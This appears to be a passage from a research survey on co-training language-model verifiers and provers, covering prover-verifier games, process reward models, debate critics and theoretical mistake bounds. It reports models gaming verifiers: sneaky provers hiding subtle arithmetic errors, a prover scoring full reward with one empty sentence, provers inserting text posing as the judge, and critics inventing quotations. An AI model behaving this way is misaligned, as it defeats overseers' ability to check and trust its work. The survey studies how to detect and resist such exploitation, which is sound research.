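The theorem assumes that the prover can represent every function from problems to solutions. A language model can represent only some of them, and its output is partly random. Training must also find the equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for neural networks. The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is available, which may be impossible for a model with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The main reward doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either,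 because it penalizes the helpful prover less for a wrong solution that scores slightly above average than for a correct one that scores below average.

"Correct" here means only that the final answer matches the key, so a verifier could satisfy the theorem and still accept invalid steps.

### Five rounds of attacks

The sneaky prover needed more training in each round before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. But the two roles shared weights, so training the helpful role might have held the sneaky one back. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky-only provers against the verifiers from five rounds, using each of the three rewards.

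The number of steps these attackers needed to find an exploit also rose. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Attackers using the main reward or the Goodharting reward could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

Training a separate attacker against each verifier gives better evidence than a falling fooling rate, because each attacker can look for new weaknesses. Two of the three rewards also differ from the one used to train the verifiers. But all three attacks use reinforcement learning on the same family of models, and a verifier that survives 8,000 steps might not survive 20,000. Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks "far from complete".

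The criterion for a successful attack is also strict. With the main and correctness-gated rewards, at least 95% of the attacker's solutions had to be wrong, and their average score had to match that of the helpful prover's correct solutions. An attacker that fooled the verifier completely on one problem in ten and failed on the rest would probably not count, even though that would be a serious weakness in a system that searches many candidates for the highest score.

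The team tested this kind of search on balanced sets of correct and incorrect solutions. In later rounds, the verifier's top-scored solution was more often correct. However, each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so the improvement may have come partly from later provers writing solutions that were easier to judge.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one solution from round 0, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In one from round 3, it calculated what two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a $50 gallon covers 400. It divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps followed correctly from that mistake: it rounded up to four gallons and charged each flatmate $100, when the right answer is three gallons and $75 each.

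GPT-4 ratings of short passages fit this pattern. The average rating of sneaky solutions rose over the rounds, while the lowest passage rating in each solution stayed very low. GPT-4 could still find the flaws, but there were fewer other errors around them.

People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions in a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month and had one minute per solution. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected this result. Learning should have made the contractors more accurate, but fatigue could explain the decline.

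The larger study, with 75 contractors and 45 seconds per solution, covered the helpful prover. Contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they could judge them about as well as the untrained prover's solutions, although the trained prover was much better at mathematics. The helpful prover was still less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer, and the paper calls this gap in accuracy the "legibility tax".

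### When the verifier is too small or too large

The game worked only for some gaps in size between the two models, measured by the compute used to pretrain them.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and garbled solutions |
| 1/1,000 | More robust over the rounds, but exploitable until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No successful attack after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
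| Equal | No gain in robustness over the rounds |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to fill its solutions with phrases about introducing "useful notations". When asked for the age of someone's father, it answered in dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a small model may be unable to check the solutions at all, in which case retraining it on more errors can't help.

The researchers suspect that the equal-sized verifier failed for a different reason, which is that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. With this verifier, the prover became good at mathematics, but its solutions were hard to read. This failure is a problem for developers who want to use copies of one model in both roles. SPC does so, although its verifier did improve in the first round.

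Both explanations are tentative. The team tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and used the same mixture for the other sizes, so the failures at the extremes may partly reflect a mixture that didn't suit those sizes. The useful range may also differ outside grade-school mathematics. For example, a small model that can check sums may be unable to check a legal argument, whatever the prover's size.

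### Recognising the role instead of the error

The correctness-gated reward led to worse results. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. The prover learned to produce wrong solutions well before it learned to make them convincing, since its accuracy dropped quickly while the verifier's score for its solutions rose slowly.

Kirchner and colleagues conjecture that the two roles had developed different styles. Most correct solutions in the later training data come from the helpful role, and most wrong ones come from the sneaky role. For example, if the sneaky prover writes longer sentences, the verifier can separate correct solutions from wrong ones by sentence length without checking the mathematics. It will fail as soon as an attacker copies the helpful style. This is the "tell" that Anil and colleagues worried about,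 and it resembles the clues that let entailment classifiers label a conclusion without reading the premise.

To test the conjecture, the team trained a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. With the main reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. This fits the conjecture, but the two rewards differ in other ways too. A more direct test would train the verifier only on pairs in which the same role wrote both solutions, so that it couldn't use the role's style as a clue.

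The variant called iterative Goodharting is close to the method this report covers, because its prover has no helpful or sneaky role. The prover is rewarded only with the verifier's score, and each round continues until fewer than 20% of its answers are correct. The verifier then trains on correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of that decline. Over the rounds, the prover generally took longer to fall below 20%, though this progress partly reversed for one verifier size. Verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's compute improved the most.

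These verifiers learned to resist the kind of attack they trained on, but only sometimes became more robust against attackers trained with the other two rewards. Removing the roles was therefore not enough to produce a generally sound verifier. The pilot study also found no significant change in how well people judged this prover's solutions.

### A verifier that asks questions

In both of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier send the prover questions before it decides, as in classical interactive proofs. They also replace the average loss with the worst case, because a verifier with a low average loss can still fail on rare inputs, which an attacker may look for. The verifier's objective is to minimise the sum of its largest error on true claims and its largest error on false ones.

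They prove that an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game is the same as a valid proof system, if one exists. Validity requires only that the rates of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones add up to less than one, so a verifier that rejects 40% of true claims and accepts 50% of false ones would qualify. In the classical theory, repeating the protocol with fresh randomness makes such errors arbitrarily rare. This may not work for a language model, because an argument that fools it once will probably fool it again.

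Hammond and Adam-Day also present an example meant to show that an equilibrium of the one-message game can be invalid when the verifier acts partly at random. As printed, the strategies they describe are not an equilibrium, because on one of the four inputs the prover could switch to a message that the verifier always accepts.

In their main experiment, the researchers took human solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into some of them, typically by changing about seven characters. They used test cases to confirm that each altered program failed. GPT-4o then argued that each program was correct, whether or not it was, while GPT-4o-mini questioned GPT-4o and gave a verdict. Over eight rounds, the researchers retrained each model from scratch on all the earlier conversations in which it had earned a reward.

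The verifier ended up about 11% more accurate than one trained alone, and there were fewer programs that it misjudged in all ten attempts. But the verifier trained alone is a poor baseline. It was reluctant to accept programs from the start, and became more so because it trained only on its own correct verdicts. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true label during training, its accuracy rose sharply, so part of the 11% probably reflects a flaw in how they trained the baseline.

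The experiment also supports a weaker claim about soundness than the theorem does. Training didn't directly minimise the worst-case loss, and the final tests used the provers that had trained with the verifier. The results therefore don't show how much effort a new attacker would need to fool the verifier, which the mathematics experiment measured using sneaky-only provers.

### Later versions of the game

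*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) takes the helpful and sneaky roles beyond mathematics and uses them to classify images. The helpful prover selects features that support the right class, while the sneaky prover selects features meant to mislead the verifier. The verifier can decline to answer, so it can resist the sneaky prover without having to name the right class from misleading evidence.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) applies a question-and-answer protocol to multiple-choice science questions. The prover is prompted to break its reasoning into small claims that the verifier can check independently, and to defend any claim the verifier challenges. This is closer to step verification than giving a whole solution a single score would be. But checking each claim does not check the inference from the claims to the answer, and true claims may not support the answer chosen.

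*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines whether earlier systems limit false acceptance for every prover strategy or only the average error over a set of tasks. The theorems for prover-verifier games cover every strategy, but the experiments test a few trained attackers on a few kinds of problem.

The most direct successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), returns to grade-school mathematics and splits the prover into two models. The solver first learns to get the right answer. The translator then learns to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

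The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the whole system (56.9%) was about as accurate as the solver alone (57.0%). Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%. That difference is much larger than the gap between roughly 60% and 80% in the OpenAI experiment, and Kim and Lee suggest that their prover may also have done worse because it had no room to work out the problem before writing its proof. They also used older, smaller models, with Llama-2-7B as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

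There is less evidence about the verifier. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which Kim and Lee take as a sign that the verifier became more robust. In their version of the original game, the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in round 4, so Kim and Lee stopped there. The verifier may have become sound by then, but the sneaky prover may also have been too weak, or the verifier may have learned to recognise its style.

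Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they printed samples. In one problem, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the solver must find the total. It correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version states that the library lent 42 books on the first day and 126 on the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

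*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns more generally that reasoning can be coherent at each point and still skip something that only a stronger model can fill in. Here the gap is easy to fill, but the training signal did not directly reward the translator for filling it. The labels depended on the final answer, so the faithful version counted as correct even though its last written step doesn't lead to 168. A step verifier would have to reject that conclusion or require the missing step.

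## Retraining on the mistakes of a prover rewarded for passing

Unlike a sneaky prover, most provers are not instructed to mislead anyone. Their developers reward them when the verifier accepts their work, so if the verifier accepts some kind of invalid step, reinforcement learning tends to make the prover write more steps of that kind. These accepted errors are useful training data for the verifier because they come from the prover it has to check.

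### Provers trained against a fixed verifier

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Its only reward was the score from a process reward model, which they did not retrain.

With a Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With a Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4% for the two runs.

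The prover exploited the two PRMs in different ways. For Skywork, it wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. For Qwen, it answered every problem with the same sentence, which announced that it would now solve the problem. That sentence contains no invalid step, so the PRM arguably made no soundness error. The fault was in the reward, which was the lowest score of any step in the solution. NLProofS scores proofs by a similar rule but requires them to end in the hypothesis. Without a requirement like this, a solution is least likely to be marked down if it makes no claims.

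Tiwari and colleagues also tested how much of the Skywork reward depended on style. They reworded the trained prover's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

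These problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning the reward with correct solutions. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run in which the reward came from the answer key, which would have shown how much the model could learn. But *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same pattern in another mathematics experiment, where the PRM's reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat.

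Ordinary tests may give little warning of this. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores of two larger PRMs nearly always changed by less than 0.1. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a small mathematics verifier did well on a fixed test after fine-tuning, but a prover trained against it learned to exploit it until training collapsed. Training against the same verifier without the fine-tuning stayed stable.

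Provers also exploit verifiers outside mathematics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), verifiers checked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. The weaker verifier agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger one on 92%. The prover trained against the weaker verifier peaked after 200 training steps, while the one trained against the stronger verifier kept improving. The stronger verifier still credited some answers with meeting criteria that the panel judged unmet.

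A verifier's errors do harm only if the prover finds them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training one prover against several deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact checker scored every output. The prover exploited a verifier that was too generous about something the prover could learn to do, such as padding its answers. Whether the prover finds an error also depends partly on chance. *Checking the Checkers* cites a mathematics experiment in which 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty and training collapsed in only five of ten runs. A developer who had done a single run could easily have concluded that the verifier was safe.

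### Ten generations of convincing wrong answers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built PRM800K, the dataset that later supplied SPC's initial training data. They sampled many solutions per problem from a fixed prover based on GPT-4, rather than training the prover to pass. From the solutions with a wrong final answer, they selected the ones their current PRM scored highest. Unless the answer check was mistaken, each of these solutions contained at least one step that the PRM had misjudged.

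People then labelled the steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. The neutral label covered ambiguous steps, so Lightman and colleagues could decide later how to count them. They used the answer key to find the solutions that fooled the PRM and relied on people to find the invalid steps, but outside mathematics people would have to find both.

Lightman and colleagues repeated this for ten generations and retrained the PRM on the latest data after each one. About 95% of the 800,000 labels came from this phase. Only 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, so the training data still included plenty of valid steps. The final PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem.

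That result doesn't show what the retraining contributed, because Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford the human labels needed to repeat the process without it. They ran a cheaper test with smaller models, using the finished PRM to supply the labels. One small PRM selected convincing solutions, most of them wrong, from 1,000 samples per problem. Training on these was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on random samples.

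But that was one round with a fixed selector. When Lightman and colleagues retrained the selector between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help, but wrote that they had "no concrete evidence to support this claim". Their experiments are good evidence for labelling the errors that fool the verifier, but not for doing so repeatedly.

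### Updating the verifier during the prover's training

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a prover and a verifier, each with seven billion parameters, that train together on mathematics. The verifier gets one update for every three the prover gets, or about 67 in a standard run of 200 prover steps. It reads a solution, judges each step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward depends on the format of its output and on whether the overall verdict matches the answer key, so nobody has to label steps. Early in training, when most solutions were wrong, the verifier learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer.

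The prover's reward combines the answer key with the verifier's step judgements. The weight on the step judgements starts at 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the learning algorithm, and decays to 0.001. The researchers chose this schedule partly to limit exploitation. By the end, the prover gains almost nothing by fooling the verifier, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a co-trained verifier can withstand a prover that gains from fooling it.

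The prover improved. With one standard algorithm, it averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a prover rewarded using the answer key alone. On four benchmarks of logic, code, common sense and tables, it scored 61.1%, compared with 57.6% for the other prover.

The verifier averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, whose score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. The best fixed PRM of similar size in the comparison averaged 42.1. The verifier scored much lower than that PRM on grade-school problems (53.1 against 70.8) but much higher on the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH (36.3 against 21.0).

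The researchers could label every step automatically in a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words. When they froze the prover, the verifier soon stopped improving, which suggests that a changing prover supplies more useful errors. But even a frozen verifier's score drifted as its prover changed, so each verifier was apparently tested on its own prover's solutions. Some of the difference between the verifiers' scores may therefore come from the solutions they were tested on.

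*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the verifier at every training step. The verifier scores whole solutions using the reference answer. Each update starts with one of the prover's solutions that a rule-based program has confirmed as correct. An assistant model rewrites the solution to end in a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new answer is wrong. The verifier is then trained to score the original above the rewritten version.

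Cooper does not train its verifier on the wrong solutions that fooled it. In this respect, Cooper is closer to the systems with an error-writing model than to the retraining loop. The updates still made a large difference to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, measured on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | about 55% |
| Fixed verifier | 38.9% as printed, 29.2% recomputed |
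| Rule-based program | 57.5% |
| Updated verifier | 58.0% |

The fixed verifier's five scores average 29.2%, which doesn't match the printed average, so the damage was worse than the paper states. Updating the verifier prevented that damage, but the updated verifier beat the rule-based program by only half a point. Cooper needs that program anyway to choose its training examples.

The updated verifier's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The updates may have repaired each weakness as the prover began to exploit it, or they may only have replaced old weaknesses with new ones too quickly for the prover to exploit any one consistently. Hong and colleagues would have had to freeze the final verifier and train a new prover against it to tell which happened.

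### Proofs without an answer key

Many mathematical proofs have no final answer to check, which makes them more like arguments in ordinary prose. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the team trained a verifier to read a written proof, list its problems and give it a score of 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematicians scored the first batch of proofs. If s is their score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earns

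1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this rule, the verifier can be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier rates whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. It is uncertain how much the criticisms improved, because the meta-verifier produced both the ratings used in the reward and the final ratings.

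The prover earns most of its reward from the verifier's score, and the rest from assessing its own proof accurately. As it improves, it writes proofs that are harder to judge, which become training data for the next verifier. To label a proof, the verifier analyses it many times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no problem in any analysis, the proof gets a 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. They report that this procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two iterations, and that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

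The procedure works well for flaws the verifier catches occasionally. If a single analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If the chance of finding it is only 0.1%, all 64 miss it 94% of the time. The flawed proof then goes into the next round as an example of a rigorous proof, and the prover earns full reward for others like it.

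Expert graders gave the finished system full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. These scores are for the prover and verifier together, after a search through many candidate proofs with 64 analyses of each. Shao and colleagues didn't compare the verifiers from successive iterations, so the contest results don't show how much the retraining helped.

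Shao and colleagues note that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses. But the verifier is sound only if the converse holds, meaning that proofs which pass all 64 are correct. The system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests they entered, leaving only four on which the verifier could have accepted a flawed final proof. On unsolved problems, the model usually pointed out the real flaws itself, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

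### One doubtful claim at a time

*RLAC* (2025) applies a similar idea to short biographies. A critic model reads a biography and names one claim that is probably false. An outside validator, FactScore, checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic gets the reward if the claim is false; otherwise the prover does. Both models train over many rounds, but the validator never changes.

The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checks every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many calls to the validator. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

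In an experiment with a smaller prover, the researchers also tried freezing the critic. The share of correct facts was slightly higher than with a trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but the prover had partly avoided being caught by the critic by writing less, and the biographies contained fewer correct facts on average (17.8 against 21.6).

By then the frozen critic was of little use. Only about 19% of the claims it named were false, hardly more than the 17.5% of all facts that were wrong in its prover's test biographies. By round 16, about 40% of the claims the trained critic named were false, when its prover's error rate was around 18%. These comparisons are rough because they mix training and test biographies, but the difference between the critics is large.

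RLAC depended on its validator's rulings. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below that of the untrained prover. This dependence limits what RLAC can do for step verification, because checking a fact is easier than checking an inference. In the example about animal shells, the premises and the conclusion may all be true, so Wikipedia could support all three sentences even though the conclusion doesn't follow. A critic could still pick out the most doubtful step in a legal or medical argument, but someone would have to judge whether it is valid.

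Other systems for open-ended text update the grading criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) does this for long research reports. *EvoRubrics* (2026) does it for open-ended writing in general, using a model that writes the criteria and learns alongside the prover.

### A trained critic for an untrained judge

Another way to protect a weak verifier is to leave it unchanged and train an opponent for the prover, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems and also played a critic that argued against each solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as judge and voted eight times. The prover's reward was the share of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share.

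Without a critic, the prover learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text presented as coming from the judge or critic. The judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly constant for much longer.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
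| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, it learned to persuade the judge by writing at length, and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevents it from explaining subtle errors properly. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often bluffed, such as by inventing quotations from the solution. Adding a rebuttal by the prover made the weakened judge more reliable and the prover more accurate, though its rebuttals also became more aggressive.

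Two variants relevant to step verification were less successful. In one, the critics didn't train with the prover, and they worked no better than having no critic, which fits RLAC's results with a frozen critic. In the other, the prover was asked to number the steps of its solution and there was no critic. Peak accuracy was lower, and accuracy then declined rapidly. Clearly separated steps are easier to check one by one, but this judge assessed only the final answer.

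*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on soundness. It reports that a critic mainly helps the judge withhold reward from bad answers the judge would otherwise have accepted. It recommends first testing on a small labelled sample whether the critic spots errors better than the judge, since debate adds little when the critic doesn't.

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than an updated reward model to keep working as provers improve, because the critic improves with the prover. They did not compare the two methods, and they warn that judges may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjects without a clear right answer.

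### Better verifiers or better provers?

Most of the main gains reported in these experiments are improvements in the prover, or in the prover and verifier together. The systems also differ in whether they ever train the verifier on the prover's errors that it accepted.

| System | When the verifier or critic changes | Source of labels | Trains on the prover's accepted errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
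| Lightman and colleagues | After each of ten generations | Answer key, then people | Yes |
| *RL Tango* | Once per three prover updates | Answer key | Yes, among all its solutions |
| *Cooper* | Every training step | Rule-based program | No |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Once per iteration | Experts, later the verifier and meta-verifier | Yes, if the labelling catches them |
| *RLAC* | Critic every round, validator never | Wikipedia | The critic does |
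| Kenton and colleagues | Critic throughout, judge never | The judge's votes | No |

A prover's accuracy is indirect evidence of its verifier's quality. If a verifier with serious weaknesses is the only source of reward, the prover's accuracy will probably fall, as it did with Cooper's fixed verifier. This evidence is weaker for *RL Tango*, where the answer key provides most of the reward and could improve the prover even with a poor verifier.

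The direct measurements mostly combine soundness with completeness. Kenton and colleagues correlate the judge's verdicts with the truth, and this correlation depends on both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) adds the rates of these two errors. The total fell when the verifier learned alongside the prover and rose when the verifier stayed fixed. This is good evidence for updating the verifier, but such a total can also fall while the verifier accepts more invalid steps, as happened with SPC on DeltaBench.

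As in the OpenAI experiment, these measurements use solutions from the current prover, which may have become easier to judge. *V₁* (2026) describes an extreme case in which one model learns to be both prover and verifier. The model may start writing empty or obviously wrong solutions because it can easily earn a reward by rejecting them, which would make its verifier score misleadingly high.

### One more imperfect target

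A retrained verifier still makes mistakes, and the prover still earns its reward by passing, so sceptics can argue that co-training only replaces one imperfect target with another. The prover also gets more feedback than the verifier. It can get as many scores from the verifier as its developers' compute allows, while the verifier can learn which steps are valid only from the labelling oracle. The verifier's disadvantage is greatest where there is no answer key and each label may take an expert several minutes.

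*RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that grading criteria updated during training adapt only to behaviour the prover has already shown, so the prover can always use a new exploit for a while before the criteria catch up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns of a worse outcome, in which the prover and verifier settle into a form of exploitation that is harder to notice. Average reward would then look stable, and developers would see no reason in the training curves to stop.

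It's true that co-training doesn't guarantee soundness, but an imperfect verifier can still be good enough for a particular training run if the prover doesn't find the verifier's remaining errors before training ends. Updating the verifier can delay their discovery considerably. Cooper's prover improved with an updated verifier and collapsed with a fixed one, although both verifiers were imperfect.

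*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) provides the closest evidence on repeated rounds outside mathematics, using models that follow everyday instructions. In each round, the reward model learns from new feedback and the prover trains against it again. Provers tended to exploit the reward models less over the rounds as those models came closer to the true preferences, though the gains also got smaller. Restarting the prover from its original weights each round was the most robust choice, and provers that kept their weights often failed to recover from early exploitation. A developer who sees a prover exploit an early verifier should therefore probably retrain both, because a better verifier may not undo what the prover has learned. But these reward models learned preferences rather than validity, and people may prefer a response that contains an invalid step.

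Some systems try to get around the shortage of labels. *CoVerRL* (2026) uses the prover's most common answer to a problem as a provisional label, and a verifier trained on these labels helps filter out the wrong ones. In one of the models tested, more than 90% of the resulting rewards were correct throughout training. The method works only when answers are short enough to tally, and it would probably fail on a fallacy that the prover commits nearly every time.

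*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes leaving the verifier unchanged, auditing some of the prover's responses, and using the true labels to correct the prover's updates directly. In a language-model experiment, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and this correction reversed the trend. The method doesn't depend on the verifier learning a general rule from a few examples, but it needs someone who can tell which responses are correct.

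## What theory says about whether the rounds end

Experiments cover only the rounds that were run. Whether further rounds would eventually stop finding errors is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on assumptions about the verifier and its training. Under favourable assumptions, the number of mistakes has a fixed limit even if an attacker chooses every step. If each round of training leaves a small share of errors, progress can stall after three rounds.

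### When one candidate verifier is perfect

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues treat learning as a choice from a class of possible verifiers. One verifier in the class gives the right verdict on every step, but nobody knows which. Steps arrive one at a time, and an attacker may choose each one after seeing all the earlier verdicts. After each verdict, the labelling oracle reveals the true label.

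The simplest strategy is elimination by majority vote. The team keeps every candidate that has matched every label so far and uses the verdict that most of them give. Whenever that verdict is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, so the team discards them. With 1,024 candidates, the first mistake leaves at most 512, the second at most 256, and the tenth leaves only the perfect one. The verifier therefore makes at most ten mistakes, however long the attack lasts.

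Suppose two candidates remain for the drug-trial argument. One rejects every step with "some" in its premises, and the other has learned the right rule. Both reject the original fallacy, so its label doesn't distinguish between them. They disagree about the version with "most", so the label on that step eliminates the wrong candidate. An attack can succeed only on steps where the candidates disagree, and those are also the steps whose labels distinguish between them.

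The same limit applies to a team that works in whole rounds. Each round with at least one fooling step removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so at most ten rounds can contain such a step.

A single false label can break this guarantee. If the oracle marks a valid step as invalid and the team discards every candidate verifier that disagrees, it permanently discards the perfect verifier. With a labelling error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false label in the first hundred is 87%. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels and classes without a perfect verifier as open problems.

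The oracle must also label steps that the verifier rejects, but in the retraining loop it labels only accepted steps. So the loop finds a completeness error only if one of the fresh valid steps triggers it.

### The price of never accepting an invalid step

All ten of the majority vote's mistakes could be soundness errors. A team might prefer a verifier that never accepts an invalid step, even while it is learning. Such a verifier can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it, because any of them might be the perfect one. When it wrongly rejects a step, the label may eliminate only one candidate.

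If exactly one of 1,024 patterns of inference is a fallacy, there are 1,024 candidate verifiers, each of which rejects a different pattern and accepts all the others. The cautious verifier has to reject every pattern the first time it appears, so an attacker can present the valid ones in turn and force 1,023 completeness errors. If the team tolerates one soundness error, the verifier can accept everything until the fallacy appears. The label then identifies the fallacy, and the verifier makes no further errors.

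To cover the cases in between, Balcan and colleagues define the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension. It extends a standard measure of how many mistakes an attacker can force. The attack forms a branching tree. At each branching point, the attacker presents a step and declares the verifier's verdict wrong, whichever it was, and the next step depends on that verdict. The attacker's labels must remain possible, so at least one candidate has to agree with all the labels along each path. For a class H and a budget of k soundness errors, the dimension

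SC-Ldim(H, k)

is the largest m for which the attacker has a tree where every path with at most k soundness errors contains at least m mistakes.

Theorem 2.6 of the paper states that some strategy makes at most k soundness errors and at most m mistakes in total on any sequence of steps. It also states that no deterministic strategy limited to k soundness errors can guarantee a lower total.

When the candidates disagree about a step, the optimal strategy compares the two possible mistakes. If it wrongly rejects the step, the candidates that accept it remain and the budget is still k. If it wrongly accepts the step, the candidates that reject it remain and the budget falls to k − 1. The strategy gives the verdict that would leave the smaller dimension if it were wrong. Once the budget is zero, it rejects any step that a remaining candidate rejects.

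For a finite class, a counting argument limits the dimension. To force m mistakes, the attacker needs a different candidate for each path through the tree, and the number of paths is at least

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, k + 1),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. With k = 1, forcing 44 mistakes takes 991 candidates and forcing 45 takes 1,036, so a class of 1,024 allows at most 44. The table compares this limit with two particular classes of the same size.

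| Soundness errors allowed | Most mistakes for any class of 1,024 | One fallacy among 1,024 patterns | Ten moves, each legal or illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 1 | 44 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The last column comes from an example about river-crossing puzzles, where the verifier has to learn which of ten moves are legal. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of rules. The verifier keeps a list of moves already shown to be legal and rejects everything else. It never accepts an illegal move, and each wrong rejection adds a move to the list, so it makes at most ten mistakes.

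Perfect soundness requires nothing extra here, although the number of candidates is the same. This suggests that soundness requires little extra when every valid step comes from a short list of moves, as it does in a formal proof system but not in ordinary prose.

A stricter limit on soundness errors can also lead to unlimited completeness errors. Balcan and colleagues describe an infinite class of geometric verifiers in d dimensions that makes at most d − 1 mistakes in total if d − 1 soundness errors are allowed. If only d − 2 are allowed, an attacker can force completeness errors forever.

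Whether perfect soundness is worth rejecting valid steps depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With a single fallacy among 1,024 patterns, it is worthwhile only if accepting the fallacy once is worse than rejecting 1,023 valid steps. That may be true when checking a drug dosage, but probably not when checking a film review.

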